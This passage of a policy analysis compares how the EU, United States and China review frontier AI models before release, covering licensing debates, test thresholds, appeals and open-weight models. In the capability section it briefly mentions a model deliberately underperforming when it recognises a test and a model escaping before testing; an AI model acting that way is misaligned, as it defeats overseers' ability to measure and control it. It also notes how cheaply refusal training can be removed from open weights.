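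Even so, an auditor who works with a company all year under the accord may be able to examine how it runs its tests, which the 30-day review does not cover, if the contracts provide enough access. This summer's incidents began with how tests were run.

### Is the American system a licence?

The administration says the order does not impose mandatory licensing, and the text supports this. Under one clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump, says the order formalises something companies already did. OpenAI, for example, had a programme that gave trusted defenders early access to models with strong hacking skills.

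Critics from both left and right think the label is misleading. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, uses the phrase "de facto AI model licensing system" in its full title. Conner asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In September, the White House asked companies to stop sharing models with AISI.

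Conner had made the case for calling it licensing in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that no single step amounts to a licence, but together they work as one when a company that has watched Anthropic lose two products receives a "request" from the same government. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that a president could secretly favour one company or political party when deciding who gets a powerful model and when.

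The centre-left think tank was not the only critic. In June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had described the order as an involuntary approval system. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that the new system could be more arbitrary than anything under Biden.

A licensing requirement, in the strict sense, makes it illegal to release a product without permission. The review does not do this. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required permits through the order, because the order relied on no statute that would allow it, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. The June directive did require a licence, but under export law and only for foreign users, so it did not formally contradict the order signed ten days earlier.

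"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, since OpenAI waited for approval that the law did not require. There is less evidence that every later release has worked this way. The arrangement also depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill, a weakness its critics mention less often. If a developer refused a review and sold its model only to Americans, the government would have to find a law that applied, and it might not find one.

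Members of Congress have proposed bills that would give oversight a firmer legal basis. Nolan reports that the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight under civilian leadership. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing, according to De Mooy. Any law that licensed models would also face the constitutional question of whether model weights count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers this unclear but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

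### China's assessment before launch

China has the clearest requirement for approval before release. Since August 2023, a company has had to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the rule covers almost any general chatbot.

The company first tests its service and prepares documents on its training data, safeguards and complaints procedure. It submits them to the cyberspace office in its province, whose officials may try the service themselves. If satisfied, they pass the file to the national administration, which can ask for changes before it issues a filing number. A company that builds an app on someone else's approved model goes through a simpler provincial registration.

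A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee specified the tests, and a national standard replaced it in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, a company had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and test the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. It could refuse no more than 5% of a sample of harmless questions, a limit meant to discourage excessive caution.

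These pass marks suit a check on everyday answers. A model that gave unacceptable answers to 8% of questions would normally pass, but it would not keep weapons knowledge from a patient attacker. The list of unacceptable content begins with threats to state power and the socialist system, and also includes discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of privacy. Hacking and biological weapons received much less attention. China's non-binding AI safety framework of September 2025 discusses weapons and loss of control, so later rules may give them more weight.

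China calls this procedure a filing rather than a licence, but companies wait for a filing number before they launch, and the authorities can order a service without one to stop. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the national procedure. The system can clearly handle many products, but outsiders can't learn from this total how many companies had to change their models or gave up.

The rules do not apply to models that a company uses only internally or for research. They concern services in mainland China, so they do not clearly cover a developer that puts a model's weights on a foreign website.

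### Triggers, reasons and appeals

| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a limit | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation by the Commission | For review, a classified test; for export controls, a Commerce Department decision | A public service in mainland China that could influence opinion |
| Who decides | The Commission | The NSA director or the Commerce Department | The Cyberspace Administration |
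| Can a company launch without approval? | Yes | Yes, unless another law applies | No |
| Does the government publish reasons? | It must give the developer reasons and publish a list of systemic-risk models | No published criteria or results for reviews | It publishes lists of approved services, but no reasons for refusals |
| Is there an appeal? | Yes, to the EU courts | No known appeal from a review; limited appeals in export cases | On paper, yes |

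A developer in the EU can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, and can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. These rights protect companies from arbitrary treatment, but a well-funded developer could use them to delay a decision for years. EU courts can suspend an order while they consider a case, and the model may be obsolete by the time they rule.

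American companies have fewer rights. Someone who loses an export decision can usually appeal to a senior official in the Commerce Department, but Congress has exempted most such decisions from the normal rules on court review. A company can still argue in court that the government violated the Constitution. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, described the voluntary review's approvals in June as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

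De Mooy proposes a remedy that would not reveal secret tests. The government would publish a maximum period for each review, and the developer could release the model when time ran out unless officials invoked a specific law. Officials would have to choose from a fixed list of outcomes and give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to a different authority. The public would get yearly figures on the number, length and results of reviews. Similar rules would improve the Chinese system too. A company there can in theory ask for an administrative review or sue, but it has good reason not to antagonise a regulator it will need for its next product.

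Customers also need some of this information. When Fable 5 became unavailable in June, businesses that depended on it had no warning and could not find out what Anthropic would have to do to restore access.

### Computing power or capability?

Computing power is an attractive trigger for regulation because a developer knows the figure before training starts and an inspector can check it against hardware and electricity bills. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations also exempts small companies and universities, since that much computing costs millions of dollars. Biden's 2023 order required developers to report to the government above 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

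But computing power is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU threshold. Five months later DeepSeek released V3, which did better on many standard tests. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold and less than a tenth of the Llama figure.

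As methods improve, highly capable models will more often fall below a fixed computing threshold. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year (an invented rate), an ability that took 4 × 10^25 operations would take 5 × 10^24 three years later, and a threshold between those figures would no longer cover it. Regulators could lower the threshold, but it would then also cover many harmless models with ordinary abilities.

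Developers can also improve a model after its main training. The EU counts the computing used for this, but De Mooy points out that some methods change what a model can do while using too little computing to matter in that count. The count also leaves out the computing a model uses while it answers, although an agent with more time to work can complete harder attacks.

A capability threshold directly addresses what governments fear. If a model can break into a defended network by itself, it hardly matters how much computing was used to build it. But capability is hard to measure. If a law set the limit at a test score of 50%, a gain like the one AISI got from a better scaffold could raise the same model's score from 45% to almost 55%. A company would also have a reason to test its model poorly, and a model that recognised the test might deliberately underperform.

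Capability tests also come late, after the developer has paid to build the model and perhaps after the model has had a chance to escape. If the limit depends on being "state-of-the-art", as in the American framework, it rises as competing models improve. A model released in 2027 with the same hacking skills as Mythos 5 might no longer qualify for review, although a hospital with old software would be just as vulnerable to it.

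A computing threshold is therefore best used to decide which developers to examine, and capability tests to decide what those developers must do next. The EU comes closest to this, because its threshold triggers a duty to test and the Commission can add models that fall below it. De Mooy recommends something similar for the United States, with further checks when a developer changes a model significantly or publishes its weights. Capability thresholds should be absolute, such as whether a model can complete a particular kind of attack, and regulators would have to publish enough about them for developers to tell whether their models meet them.

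A good test of one model can still miss what happens when many agents work together, as when OpenAI's agents left notes for one another. De Mooy argues that reviews should eventually cover the whole system of agents, tools and permissions, and hold whoever assembles it responsible.

### After the weights are public

The Commission can order a developer to withdraw an open-weight model from the EU market, and websites that host it may have to remove it, but copies already downloaded stay in use. EU rules also do little about people who modify their copies. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Training a model to stop refusing requests might take 10 million tokens, less than a millionth of the 15 trillion in the earlier example.

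The American framework explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who follows AI policy, told Axios that a voluntary cooperation scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights, so the framework leaves out many of the models that worry Washington most.

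Critics disagree about who gains from this. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, told Axios that it could help Chinese companies, because they avoid the delay. According to Nolan, some American developers of open models fear that customers may prefer closed products because they see them as having government approval.

Governments still have some control over the companies that host open models or deal with their developers. The Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. It also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would restrict American companies' dealings with them. Khawam argues that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. Such measures could keep a risky model out of banks and public services, and make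 it more expensive to use for people without powerful computers. They would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group that can rent computers in another country.

American courts may allow even less. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. A government that wants to hold back an open model therefore has to act before the developer publishes it. In early December 2026, only the EU clearly required developers to assess the danger before publication.
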